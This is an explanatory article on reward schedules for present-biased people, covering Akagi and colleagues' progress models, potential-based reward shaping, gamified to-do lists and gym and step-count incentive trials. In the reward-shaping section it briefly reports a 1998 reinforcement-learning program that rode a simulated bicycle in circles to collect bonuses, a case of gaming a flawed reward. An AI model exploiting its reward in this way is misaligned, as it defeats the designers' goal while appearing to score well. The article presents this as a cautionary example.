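A person with β = 0.3 who receives a single payment of 1 at the end does 0.3/1.3, or 23 per cent, of the work on the first day. On the second day the payment seems worth 0.3, so they will make at most √0.3 = 0.548 of progress. This has to cover the remaining 77 per cent of the work, so the highest reachable goal is 0.712. If the sponsor instead pays 0.5 for each day's work, each payment seems worth 0.15, and the person will make up to √0.15 = 0.387 of progress per day. The two days total 0.775, so splitting the payment makes a higher goal reachable.

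For a person with β = 0.8, the difficulty is getting them to start. They will accept a single goal if its square is at most 1 + β, which allows progress of up to 1.342. Two payments of 0.5 produce progress of √0.4 each, a total of 1.265, so one payment is better.

| β | Share of the work done on day one under one payment | Progress with one payment | Progress with two payments |
|---|---|---|---|
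| 0.3 | 23% | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.061 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 44% | 1.342 | 1.265 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.414 | 1.414 |

Splitting the task and its reward evens out the work, which saves effort, but each day's undiscounted effort must then be justified by a payment discounted to β times its value. With a single payment, a person on day one discounts tomorrow's effort as much as the reward, and so will accept a bigger goal. The better arrangement changes at β = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. People without present bias make the same progress either way.

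Akagi and colleagues conclude that sponsors should fit the schedule to the person. The two-day case suggests that this could help a lot. Suppose a sponsor has one worker with β = 0.3 and one with β = 0.8. If both must have the same scheme and both must finish, the best scheme makes two payments and gets progress of 0.775 from each worker. With separate schemes, the average is about 1.06 per worker. However, the sponsor has to know each person's β. It can't just let people choose, because both schemes pay 1 and the one meant for the more biased worker requires less progress.

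For longer jobs, a quick method finds the best division. It scores each possible interval between payments so that the division with the highest total score produces the most progress. In the two-day case, for β below 0.618, one interval of two days scores β(1 + β)² and two intervals of one day score 2β in total. The method finds the best total for one period, then for two, and so on, each time trying every length for the first interval and adding the best total already found for the remaining time. It then divides the reward among the chosen intervals in proportion to their scores. The method assumes that the person thinks about only one interval at a time.

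When α = 2, paying in every period is best if β is 0.414 or less, and paying once at the end is best if β is 0.5 or more. In between, the best interval between payments is roughly β²/(1 − 2β) periods, rounded up, which is 6 for β = 0.48. Splitting the reward can greatly increase the progress of strongly biased people. Over a hundred periods, a person with β = 0.2 makes progress of 4.47 if the reward is split into a hundred payments and 1.22 if it is paid all at once.

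### How much depends on long-run patience

All of these results set δ to 1. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2025) removed that assumption and found that the best interval is very sensitive to δ within the range that studies have estimated for people. They put those estimates at about 0.90 to 0.99 for δ and 0.5 to 0.9 for β. For a person with β = 0.7 on a hundred-period job with α = 2, their formula gives an interval of about 3 periods at δ = 0.90, 4 at 0.95 and 8 at 0.99. At δ = 1, it gives a single payment after all hundred periods.

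Choosing the wrong interval often loses little progress, though. By the same formula, paying this person every 3 periods when 8 would be best loses about 2 per cent of the progress, and paying every 8 when 3 would be best loses about 8 per cent. Making a single payment when δ is 0.99 loses about 18 per cent. A sponsor who is unsure of δ would therefore do better to divide the reward into too many payments than to pay only at the end.

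Because δ applies to one period, a yearly estimate has to be converted before it goes into a model whose periods are days or weeks. A δ of 0.95 a year is about 0.999 a week, and at that value the best interval for β = 0.7 is about 25 weeks.

### When finer splitting is always better

*A Continuous-time Tractable Model for Present-biased Agents*, by Akagi, Kim and Kurashima, reaches a different answer by modeling discounting differently. Time is continuous, and a benefit at delay t counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where a higher k means more impatience. Under this hyperbolic discounting, value drops steeply at first and then more gently, with no sudden fall between now and the next period.

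For α = 2, they proved that the best schedule with any given number of payments uses equal payments at equal intervals, and that adding payments always increases progress. With k = 1, a job of length 10 and a total reward of 1, progress is 1.90 with one payment, 2.30 with two and 2.74 with ten. As the number of payments grows, progress approaches √10, or about 3.16, for every k, so the effect of impatience disappears in the limit.

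Akagi, Kim and Kurashima do not explain the disagreement. One likely cause is the delay before each payment. In the period-by-period model, even the earliest payment comes one step late and loses a fraction 1 − β of its value, however finely the sponsor splits the reward. In continuous time, the sponsor can make the delay as short as they like by splitting the reward. If each payment of 0.5 in the two-day job arrived with that day's effort, everyone would do √0.5 a day and reach 1.414, whatever their β. So the choice between the models again depends largely on whether people experience a payment as immediate.

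Akagi, Kim and Kurashima suggest the period-by-period model for people who plan in natural units, such as a student who meets a supervisor every week, and the continuous model for work without such divisions.

### Goals set to be missed

The sponsor in these examples could set only reachable goals. Without that rule, it can sometimes get more work by promising a reward that the person will never collect, as Alice did with her car wash. For the person with β = 0.2 and a hundred periods, the best reachable goal for a single payment is 1.22. If the sponsor sets a goal of about 4.5 instead, the person works for more than ninety periods and makes progress of about 1.88 before giving up, so the sponsor gets over 50% more progress and pays nothing.

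Setting an unreachable goal doesn't always increase progress. In the two-day job, the highest goal that a person with β = 0.3 would start on is 1.14, and they would make progress of only 0.263 before quitting, compared with 0.712 under the best reachable goal. Unreachable goals increase progress most for people with a low β and a δ close to 1, who care about a distant reward but keep postponing the work. Under the continuous hyperbolic model, unreachable goals never produce more progress than the best reachable goal.

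Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima warn that unreachable goals raise ethical concerns and can damage motivation, and they excluded such goals when designing reward schedules. The conference version of *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) adds that repeated failure may undermine people's confidence, that they may stop trusting whoever sets the goals, and that the losses fall mostly on those with the strongest present bias. A sponsor could also do harm by accident, since a goal that suits a patient person may be unreachable for a less patient colleague. In the hundred-period example, honest payments in every period would have produced 4.47, more than twice as much as the unreachable goal, though the sponsor would have had to pay for it.

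### What experiments have yet to test

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have tested these schedules directly. NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company that employs Akagi and his co-authors, announced the first progress model as a theoretical result and said that validation on real tasks would follow (NTT, 2024). Akagi, Kim and Kurashima call the lack of empirical validation a significant limitation, and in 2026 Akagi and Kurashima were still asking for experiments to decide between the models. The newest work on task graphs, by Belova and colleagues, is also theoretical.

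The closest evidence concerns dividing goals without dividing rewards. In *Motivational Goal Bracketing*, Nafziger and Koch ran a week-long online experiment in which some people set a daily work goal and others set one goal for the week. Those with daily goals aimed higher in total and did more work. This fits the idea that dividing work into smaller pieces helps, but people chose their own goals, and the comparison doesn't show whether a patient person would have done better with a single payment.

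Small goals also reduce flexibility, which has no value in the progress models because nothing unexpected happens in them. *A field experiment on subgoal framing to boost volunteering* (2022) compared a goal of 200 hours a year with goals of 8 hours every two weeks and 4 hours every week, on the reasoning that smaller goals are more concrete but less flexible. A volunteer who falls ill for a week can still meet the yearly goal but misses that week's goal.

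A direct test would estimate each person's β and δ, then randomly assign people to receive either one payment or several with the same total. The period-by-period model predicts that splitting the payment will help people with a low β and hinder some people with a higher β, while the continuous model predicts that it will help everyone. Trials, including one that paid people in India for walking, have varied how often people receive payment, but they have not used the goals and intervals that these models prescribe.

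## Points that bring the payoff forward without changing the best plan

The schedules so far have to suit each person's β, because a payment that keeps one person going can lead another to take the money and quit. Computer scientists met a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Learning is slow if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so programmers add bonuses along the way, which is called reward shaping. Badly chosen bonuses can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for moving towards its goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

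*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known faults of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular mathematical form, and proves that bonuses with that form do not change the best plan.

### Why the bonuses cancel

The designer gives each state of progress s a number Φ(s), its potential, which measures how good it is to be there. A move from s to the next state s′ earns a bonus of

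γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor per move and plays the same part as δ. Suppose a plan passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Discounted to the start, its bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential at the end is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. All plans begin at s₀, so the bonuses change every plan's total by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The cyclist gains nothing by circling, because moving away from the goal loses the points earned by moving towards it.

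*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single moves around a loop may earn positive bonuses, although completing the loop can't raise the total. The theorem also shows that if the designer knows nothing further about the task, no other kind of bonus for moving between states, apart from a simple rescaling of the rewards, is sure to preserve the best plan.

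For tasks that end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also requires the potential to be zero in every final state. Quitting is a final state too, so a person who quits must lose any potential they have built up.

Any Φ that meets this condition preserves the ranking, but the most useful one is the value of the best plan from each state onwards. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) notes that, with this Φ, the best plan is worth exactly zero from every state once the bonuses are included. The best next move earns zero today and any worse move earns less, so a person can choose correctly by looking only at today, and β no longer matters because it affects only the weight on later days.

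### The three-step project with points

The steps in the earlier project cost 1, 8 and 1, and the reward is 12, with γ = 1. The net value still to come, Φ, is 2 at the start, 3 after the first step, 11 after the second and 0 at the end.

| Position | Φ | Bonus for the next step | Original payment | New payment | Charge for quitting here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
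| After step one | 3 | 11 − 3 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| After step two | 11 | 0 − 11 = −11 | 12 | 1 | 11 |

The new payments add up to 10 because the bonuses subtract the constant Φ(s₀) = 2 from the original total of 12. If the sponsor pays that 2 at the start, the person receives 2, 1, 8 and 1, which brings the total back to 12 and changes only the timing of the payments.

The points for each step now equal the effort it takes, so going on has a net value of zero at every step, while quitting means a loss of 2, 3 or 11. A person with no present bias has the same margins in favour of going on under the end reward. With the points, these margins apply to everyone, including the person with β = 0.3 who would never have started for the end reward.

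The charge doesn't keep people in a plan that is no longer worth finishing. Suppose the second step turns out to cost c instead of 8. Continuing is worth 8 − c and quitting is worth −3, so people continue as long as c is at most 11. A person with no present bias would use the same limit under the end reward. But a fixed penalty of 15 for quitting would keep that person working even if the step cost 20.

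### Getting money back from people who quit

With cash, all of this depends on quitters repaying everything they have received. Someone who quits after the first step must return 3, and someone who quits after the second must return 11. Quitters then end up with nothing, as they would if the reward came only at the end.

If quitters keep the money, going on and quitting are both worth zero, so even the smallest setback makes people quit. For example, if the second step takes 8.1 units of effort, everyone quits after the first, having received 3 for an effort of 1. A sponsor who can't recover payments should therefore hold back the surplus of 2 until the end, as in the earlier (1, 8, 3) schedule.

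Repayment can make even the equal split of 4, 4 and 4 work, though no one finished the plan under it when quitters kept their money. At the second step, going on is worth −4 + 3β and quitting means repaying 4, so people continue whatever their β. The sponsor doesn't need to know how hard each step is, but knowing it allows a split with a wider margin for error. Under the equal split, people continue if the second step takes effort of up to 8 + 3β, which is 8.9 for the person with β = 0.3. Under 2, 1, 8 and 1, the limit is 11 for everyone.

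With repayment, the sponsor also doesn't need to know β. If the only reward comes at the end, the sponsor must offer about 1.6 times as much to suit everyone with β of at least 0.3 as to suit someone known to have β = 0.5. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* studies such ratios for designers who can charge fees for straying from a route. It defines the "price of uncertainty" as the smallest ratio between the reward that works for every β in a range and the reward needed for one particular β. In the three-step project with enforceable repayment, offering 12 is enough for everyone, so the sponsor doesn't have to offer more when β is unknown.

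Such a contract is easier to sell than a pure penalty, because naive people expect to finish and it brings their money forward. It is harder to enforce, because a quitter may have spent the money, and the people who most need early cash are the least able to return it. A delay in collecting also weakens the threat, since a debt of 3 due next month feels like 0.9 today to a person with β = 0.3. Someone who falls ill after the second step owes 11 after doing nine-tenths of the work, so a sponsor would probably want to waive some debts, which would encourage excuses. No published trial appears to have tested step-by-step recovery of this kind.

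Points avoid the problem of collection, since an app can simply deduct them. But people have to care about them. Suppose the sponsor pays the 12 in cash at the end and issues the bonuses and charges as points, and a person feels each point as worth a fraction w of a unit of cash. At the second step, the margin in favour of going on is

−8 + 11[w + β(1 − w)]

The person therefore acts as if their β had risen to w + β(1 − w). If w is 0.5, a β of 0.5 becomes 0.75, just above the 8/11 (about 0.73) needed to finish. A β of 0.3 becomes 0.65, so that person starts the project but still quits at the hard step. If someone doesn't value the points at all, w is zero and their behavior stays the same.

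### Points in a planning game

Lieder, Chen, Krueger and Griffiths tried the method on people in four online experiments published in 2019. In the first, 186 people played 24 rounds of a game in which they flew an aeroplane between six cities. Each flight made a profit or a loss, and the round had a one-in-six chance of ending after each flight. The best circuit included losses that deterred people, and they had to look four flights ahead to see that it was profitable overall.

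One group saw the true profits. For a second group, the experimenters added bonuses based on the exact value of being in each city, so the best flight always showed the highest number. A third group's bonuses used a rough potential, the distance to the most profitable city. The fourth group got 50 points for every flight that brought them closer to that city and lost nothing for flying away, much as in the cyclist example. This scheme made a bad shortcut look better than the best circuit.

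The experimenters judged everyone by the true profits. The median player lost 18.75 points a round without bonuses and gained 5 with the exact bonuses. The rough potential also helped, but less, and the simple bonus of 50 made no significant difference.

The second experiment, with 316 people, tested whether stars in the game could have the same effect. They did when each flight showed a single number of stars that combined its profit and its bonus, and the median result rose from a loss of $0.73 a round to a gain of $0.17. When the game showed the bonus separately and left players to add it to the profit, the median was a loss of $0.50, not significantly better than with no stars.

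These two experiments support the mathematics but provide little evidence about present bias. Each game lasted less than half an hour, and players may have done badly because looking four flights ahead is difficult even for patient people.

### Points for essays

The third experiment is closer to a long plan. The experimenters gave 111 people ten days to finish five writing assignments, with a $20 bonus for completing all five. Anyone who fell short got only $3 for each hour's worth of completed work. Some people saw a plain to-do list, and others saw one that gave every assignment the same number of points. For the rest, the experimenters computed each assignment's value from how much closer it brought the writer to the bonus, counting the remaining effort, so harder assignments earned more. They showed these values as either points or virtual dollars.

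| To-do list | Share who finished all five |
|---|---|
| No points | 58.6% |
| Equal points | 53.6% |
| Computed values, shown as points | 78.6% |
| Computed values, shown as dollars | 92.3% |

Together, the computed values raised completion from 56 to 85 per cent. The difference between points and dollars was not statistically significant, with fewer than 30 people in each group.

Almost all of the gain came from getting people to start. Computed points raised the share who completed a first assignment from 60 to 87 per cent. With or without the points, about 95 per cent of those who completed one finished all five. The experiment is good evidence that the points reduce procrastination at the outset, but weak evidence about whether they prevent abandonment, because hardly anyone who had started gave up.

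In the fourth experiment, people had a week to work on a list of ten assignments. Five belonged to a project that paid $20 and five to an equally long project that paid $1. One group saw computed points, which were negative for the $1 project, another saw points in proportion to an assignment's length, and a third saw no points. In the group with computed points, 11 per cent did any work on the $1 project, compared with 42 per cent of those with points for length and 33 per cent of those with none. But the groups finished the $20 project at similar rates, with 42 per cent for computed points, 37 per cent for points for length and 35 per cent for no points. The experimenters suggest that the longer list discouraged everyone and left too few finishers to detect an effect.

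The points had no cash value in either writing experiment, so they may have worked as information about which task was worth doing, as small rewards in themselves, or as both. The difference matters to a sponsor because information helps people who have misjudged the plan, but a present-biased person who already knows the essay is worthwhile needs an immediate reward.

### Where the values come from

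The designer has to know what each state is worth. In the writing experiments, other workers had rated the assignments in advance, and the bonus was a known sum. A real to-do list has no such ratings or known bonus. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (2020) computes the points from a model of the list and rescales them so that they add up to the value of the goals, which has the same effect as awarding the constant 2 at the start. Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning*, extended the method to longer lists by planning first among goals and then among the tasks within each. They checked its points against exact solutions in a set of case studies, which can reveal errors in the arithmetic but not a user's wrong guess about what a goal is worth.

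A patient person can ignore a badly chosen Φ because the bonuses cancel over the whole plan. But the theorem does not protect people with a strong bias toward the present from it, and they are the ones who most need help. They follow today's points even when those points lead away from the best plan.

People do not follow points blindly, though. Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, asked 353 people to design chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique, and in the last phase showed them a score after every change. Half saw a relevant score, which measured how closely the chair resembled other people's designs for the same goal. The others saw a score that followed an arbitrary pattern. The average score rose by 19 points with the relevant score and by about 10 with the arbitrary one. Chairs made under the arbitrary score scored higher when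 the researchers rescored them with the relevant one, which suggests that people had kept working towards the goal. Some people reported ignoring the score. For "unique" chairs, people found the relevant score no more useful than the arbitrary one, which makes sense because the relevant score rewarded resemblance. The task took minutes and everyone received the same hourly pay, so the study does not show whether a score keeps people going.

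Another approach is to fit the incentives to each person's impatience. Sukumar, Ward and colleagues (2022) did this in *Overcoming Temptation* for choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. Their personalised incentives made players wait longer in a simulated queue.

### When the points stop

Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, applied the method to the habit of drinking water. They recruited 132 people, who each chose a daily moment for drinking water and reported to a chatbot for 21 days. In their model, a habit has a strength s between 0 and 1, and drinking the water takes effort 1 − s. The computed reward for drinking it is also 1 − s, so it equals the effort, like the payments of 1, 8 and 1. The chatbot multiplied the reward by 13 and rounded it to get the points. Someone who had drunk the water on two of the previous seven days would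 gain 9 points for drinking it and lose 4 for missing it.

People who got points drank the water on an average of 14.7 of the 21 days, compared with 11.6 both for people who got reminders and praise without points and for people who got none of these. In the two weeks after the points stopped, the groups no longer differed, and the points never produced a stronger habit by people's own ratings. The groups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting effect. It also had no group with a flat number of points, so it can't show that the computed values mattered. Scores started at zero and could turn negative, which Lieder and colleagues think may have discouraged people. They plan to give users some points, such as 20, for setting the intention, which is again a constant added at the start.

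Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work*, tested a program that deducted 2.5 points when users strayed from their chosen task and another 1.3 every seven seconds until they returned. Returning earned them 1 point. Of the 235 people recruited, 127 completed the study. Those who got this feedback scored 300 on average on a measure of focus, against 126 for the control group, and they rated their own motivation and productivity higher. They made no more progress than the control group towards the goal they had set for the study. Their focus did not improve significantly faster from session to session, and they did no better on a general test of attention. The feedback included sounds, faces and reminders as well as points, so the gain in focus can't be credited to the points alone.

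The effect stops when the points stop. This matters a great deal for exercise or saving, but it may not matter for a plan that ends, such as a course or a thesis, provided the points last until the final step. Wirzberger and colleagues suggest making the feedback rarer and slower as people improve, so that they don't come to depend on it. That would suit someone learning a skill, but a person whose β has not changed will face the same temptation as before on the first day without points.

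## Two exercise trials that moved a fixed budget in time

Regular exercise is a long plan with no end, so a company that wants its employees to exercise can't hold the reward back until they finish. It usually pays for each gym visit or each step, and has to decide how to spread its budget over the weeks. Two randomised trials compared ways of spreading a fixed budget. People in both trials earned money only for exercise they had already done, so nobody could be paid for exercise they then skipped. But paying more at the start still left less to earn later.

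### The gym and its payment schedules

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2020), in *The Structure of Health Incentives*, ran the longer trial at the headquarters of a Fortune 500 company. The company gym was open on weekdays, and membership cost employees $12.96 every two weeks. Of the 980 employees in the analysis, 371 were already members and 609 were not. Everyone typed in an ID number on arrival, so the researchers had a record of each visit.

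| Schedule | Who could get it | Payment per visit, for up to two visits a week | Most a person could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Members and non-members | $10 for 8 weeks | $160 |
| Front-loaded | Members and non-members | $25 for 2 weeks, then $5 for 6 weeks | $160 |
| Short | Non-members | $10 for 4 weeks | $80 |
| On and off | Members | $10 in 8 weeks out of 16, chosen at random | $160 |
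| Control | Members and non-members | Nothing | $0 |

The front-loaded schedule put $100 of the $160 into the first two weeks. Non-members on any of the paid schedules also got $25 for joining, to make up for the trouble of enrolling and taking a fitness assessment. All payments were gift cards for shops or petrol stations.

### What the early money was for

Carrera and colleagues expected front-loading to help people who mean to join the gym but keep putting it off. Their model treats joining as a one-off start-up cost, on top of the effort of each visit. Suppose a naive woman has β = 0.5. A workout takes effort equivalent to $10 and brings later benefits worth $16, so a visit feels worth −10 + 0.5 × 16 = −$2. Joining takes time and trouble equivalent to $30. If she doesn't join today, she expects to join tomorrow, when the $30 feels like only $15, so waiting seems to save her $15. She therefore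 joins today only if she is paid more than $15 + $2 = $17 for today's visit. A payment of $25 is enough, but $10 is not. Once she has joined, she needs only a little over $2 a visit, so she keeps going when the payment drops to $5.

Suppose a man with the same β is already a member. A workout takes 16 in effort and brings 18 in later benefits, so a visit feels worth −7 to him. He will go for $10 or $25 but not for $5. He therefore exercises for eight weeks under constant pay but stops after two under front-loaded pay. Which schedule does better overall depends on how many people are like her and how many are like him.

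### Front-loading and the decision to join

Over the eight weeks, 4.6 per cent of non-members in the control group joined the gym and used it at least once. The constant and front-loaded schedules each raised this by 10 percentage points, to about 15 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for each effect, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 3 to 17 points. Both schedules therefore increased uptake, but the larger early payments don't seem to have brought in more people than the constant payments did.

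The comparison between the two schedules is much less precise. With about 180 non-members in each group, the interval for the difference is roughly 7 points either way. The true join rate under front-loading could therefore be anywhere from half to one and a half times the rate under constant pay. The trial had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about 10 points or more, which is as large as the whole effect of paying people.

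People who want to join but keep delaying should be most common among the 19 per cent of non-members who said they were probably or definitely interested. In that group, 33 per cent joined under constant pay, 24 per cent under front-loaded pay and 14 per cent with no pay. Each paid schedule had only about 35 of these people, but there is no sign that front-loading worked better than constant pay for the people it was meant to help.

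The total on offer may matter more than its timing. The short schedule also paid $10 a visit but offered half as much in all, and it raised joining by only 3 points, with an interval from −3 to 10. In the model, people who are putting off joining respond only to the highest payment available on a single day, so the short schedule should attract as many of them as the constant one. People with no real interest in the gym add up what they could earn before deciding, so they prefer the longer schedule. The difference between the two schedules came from non-members who exercised two days a week or less. Constant pay raised joining in this group by 13 points, while the short schedule had no effect, though Carrera and colleagues had not planned to split the group this way.

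Carrera and colleagues also changed their interpretation of the joining result. In a 2017 version, they concluded that people weigh a programme's whole value and barely discount it over eight weeks, which leaves little room for present bias. In the later version, they allow that some people may have been procrastinating but that $10 was already enough to get them to join.

The $25 for joining makes that second reading more plausible. If the woman in the example feels the bonus as soon as she joins, it cuts her start-up cost from 30 to 5. She then joins for any payment above $4.50, and the two schedules work equally well on her. The limit of two paid visits a week also weakened the test. Someone who put off joining from Monday to Tuesday lost no money, so the payment discouraged delay only on Thursday and Friday.

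*The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a review of workplace schemes by Vitzthum, Krüger and Weyh (2024), does not report how soon people received the gift cards. If the cards came weeks later, a person with β = 0.5 would have valued the $25 at $12.50 and the $10 at $5, halving the gap between the schedules.

Once people had joined, their gym visits rose and fell with the payments. In the first four weeks, both eight-week schedules raised the share of non-members visiting in a given week by about 11 points. In the next four, the effect stayed near 11 points under constant pay and fell to 7 under front-loaded pay. After the payments ended, the effect was 3 to 4 points under either eight-week schedule and just under 2 under the short one. Each of these last estimates has a margin of error of 3.5 points, which is too wide to rank the three schedules by how many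 lasting gym users they produced.

### Front-loading and people who already used the gym

Among existing members, the schedules did differ in their effects. Before the trial, 62 per cent of the control group visited in a given week, and the average was 1.9 visits. The table shows how far each schedule raised these figures above the control group's, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the standard errors.

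| Schedule | Share visiting, weeks 1–8 | Visits a week, weeks 1–8 | Share visiting, weeks 9–16 | Visits a week, weeks 9–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 18 points (9 to 28) | 0.43 (0.17 to 0.70) | 9 points (0 to 19) | 0.23 (−0.07 to 0.54) |
| Front-loaded | 12 points (3 to 21) | 0.44 (0.20 to 0.67) | 1 point (−8 to 9) | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.47) |
| On and off | 11 points (2 to 20) | 0.43 (0.17 to 0.70) | 14 points (5 to 23) | 0.49 (0.18 to 0.81) |

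Over the sixteen weeks, the share of members visiting averaged 7.5 percentage points lower under front-loaded pay than under constant pay. If the two schedules were equally good, a gap that large would occur only about one time in forty.

Front-loading did badly because the extra early money added few visits and the later cut lost many. In the first two weeks, paying $25 raised the share of members visiting by 21 percentage points and paying $10 raised it by 18, not a significant difference. Over the next six weeks, $5 raised the share by 9 points, while $10 still raised it by 18. Compared with a steady $10, front-loading gained about three visitors per hundred members each week for two weeks, then lost about nine each week for six. Many members seem to have been like the man in the example, and few would come for $25 but not for $10.

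The two schedules nevertheless produced the same average number of extra visits during the payment period. Occasional users, who had usually visited less than twice a week before the trial, made 0.77 extra visits a week under constant pay and 0.49 under front-loaded pay. Regular users, who already averaged nearly three visits a week, added 0.18 under constant pay and 0.35 under front-loaded pay. The standard errors are between 0.16 and 0.19, so these differences between the schedules could be due to chance. If they are real, front-loading worked better than constant pay for regular users but worse for occasional users, who were the most likely to give up.

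In the model, each workout makes the next one a little more attractive, and this habit fades when a person misses sessions. If the habit forms fast enough, two weeks of generous pay could keep people exercising even after they no longer get paid. The results after week 8 don't show this, since attendance fell as soon as the payment dropped to $5.

Constant pay had a larger effect after payments ended. In the eight weeks after they stopped, the share of members visiting was still 9 percentage points above the control group's, half the effect during payment. An earlier four-week programme at the same gym had kept only 21 per cent of its effect, which suggests that longer payment builds a stronger habit. By weeks 17 to 24, the difference in the share visiting had fallen to 5.5 points, and there was no increase in the number of visits. In weeks 9 to 16, the number of visits shows no clear sign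 of habit under either schedule, so the evidence that constant pay builds a stronger habit comes only from the share of members visiting.

### Paying in some weeks and not in others

If habits build up and then fade, a sponsor might do better to stop paying for a while, as people keep exercising out of habit, and start again before the habit wears off. Carrera and colleagues tested this with the on-and-off schedule. Members on it learned by email each week whether they would be paid for exercising the following week.

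This schedule paid members in about half of the first eight weeks, so if they had formed no habit, it should have had half the effect of constant pay over that period. It had 60 per cent of the effect on the share of members who visited and the full effect on the number of visits. In weeks without pay, these members still made 0.31 more visits than the control group in the first half of the programme and 0.38 more in the second half.

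The weekly emails might explain some of this, since they also served as reminders. Carrera and colleagues cite another study in which weekly reminders raised gym visits by 3 per cent. In this trial, that would be only about 0.06 visits a week, far too few to account for the visits in unpaid weeks. Over 24 weeks, the on-and-off schedule did about as well as constant pay, with no statistically significant difference between them. It cost less per extra visit, at $12.74 compared with $22.76 for constant pay and $19.42 for front-loaded pay, but these costs are uncertain because the effects were estimated imprecisely.

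However, spreading the same money over a longer period can put off people who have to pay fees throughout. The researchers first offered the on-and-off schedule to non-members too, but dropped it after hearing that people were reluctant to pay sixteen weeks of fees for eight weeks of incentives. The fees would have come to about $104 of the possible $160, compared with $52 under the eight-week schedules.

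*Effectiveness of intermittent cash incentives to increase step counts*, a 2024 paper, points to similar results in addiction treatment, including a trial in which intermittent rewards supported abstinence from cocaine as well as continuous ones did. In the prize systems it discusses, though, people have a chance of winning something each time they succeed, whereas the gym told its members in advance which weeks would pay.

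### A payment per step that rose, fell or stayed the same

The second trial was larger and shorter, and it included a back-loaded schedule. *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults* (Bachireddy, Joung and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on an online platform that records people's steps and normally pays them 10 cents per 10,000. The researchers chose 3,515 users from the less active 70 per cent, who averaged about 6,800 steps a day, and randomly divided them into four groups of roughly 880. For two weeks in June 2014, three of the groups earned an average of twenty times the usual rate. Someone who took the same number of steps every day would have earned the same total on any of the three schedules.

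The table compares each schedule with the usual rate, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Schedule | Pay per 10,000 steps | Extra steps a day during payment | First week afterwards | Third week afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $2.00 every day | 307 (92 to 522) | 330 (21 to 638) | −23 (−177 to 132) |
| Falling | $3.50, cut by 50 cents every two days to $0.50 | 97 (15 to 179) | 21 (−85 to 127) | 60 (−47 to 167) |
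| Rising | $0.50, raised by 50 cents every two days to $3.50 | 2 (−82 to 85) | −68 (−175 to 38) | −76 (−187 to 35) |

People given constant pay walked more than those given rising or falling pay, both during the payments and in the week after them, but the effect had gone by the third week. The lead over rising pay is fairly secure. The lead over falling pay during the two weeks of payments was 210 steps, with an interval from −6 to 425. This just misses the usual standard of significance, although Bachireddy and colleagues call it significant in their discussion. It is significant in their second analysis, which leaves out days with fewer than 2,000 recorded steps. In the main analysis, they replaced the counts for those days with the person's average from before the trial.

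The result for constant pay is also surprisingly imprecise, with an interval more than twice as wide as either of the other two, although the groups were the same size. A few people with very large changes in their step counts could have widened the interval and pulled the average up.

The effects were small in any case. An extra 307 steps a day is less than 5 per cent of what these people already walked. At $2.00 per 10,000 steps, the extra steps earned them about 86 cents over the fortnight. The average payment in the constant group was $15.48, so nearly all the money went on steps people would have taken anyway.

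### Why constant pay did better

Getting started can't have been much of an obstacle in the step trial, because everyone already had a pedometer and an account. That may be one reason falling pay, which resembles the front-loaded gym schedule, did no better than constant pay.

The diminishing returns in the gym trial can explain only part of the result. If each increase in the rate adds fewer steps than the one before, a steady $2.00 will produce more steps than a mix of higher and lower rates, but the mix should not do very badly. If $2.00 produces 307 extra steps a day, people should walk at least that many extra on the six days that pay more than $2.00, and on the lower-paying days the extra steps should shrink no faster than the rate. Rising and falling pay should therefore each have produced about 240 extra steps a day or more, but rising pay produced 2 and falling pay produced 97.

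Chance may have exaggerated the effect of constant pay. If the true effect is near the bottom of its interval, at 92 steps, then by the same reasoning we would expect only about 70 for the other two schedules, which is compatible with both results. Or the changing rates may have put people off for reasons unrelated to the size of the payments. Bachireddy and colleagues suggest that a constant rate is easier to remember, and that earning different amounts for the same walk may seem confusing or unfair. On the seventh day, everyone got a reminder and a statement of earnings, and all three schedules paid $2.00. Steps rose around that time, most in the constant group, so something other than that day's rate affected how much people walked.

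Diminishing returns also don't predict that falling pay will do better than rising pay, since both use the same seven rates. People on falling pay took 95 more steps a day, with an interval from 11 to 179. Early money may help get people moving. However, the two groups already differed in average step counts before the trial, and the gap is not significant in the second analysis.

Two weeks is also a short time to form a habit. The trial's registration, as listed by Veeva, described a month of payments followed by a month of observation, but Bachireddy and colleagues eventually reported two weeks of payments.

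### Evidence that points the other way

Some researchers still recommend spending early. *An Adaptive Optimization Approach to Personalized Financial Incentives* (2023) simulated a weight-loss programme and found that larger payments in the first weeks improved the outcome. Simulated people who received generous early payments needed less money later to keep losing weight. The gym's members showed no such carry-over when their pay dropped to $5. The simulated programme could also move the money it saved to whoever needed it most, while each employee in the gym trial had a fixed maximum.

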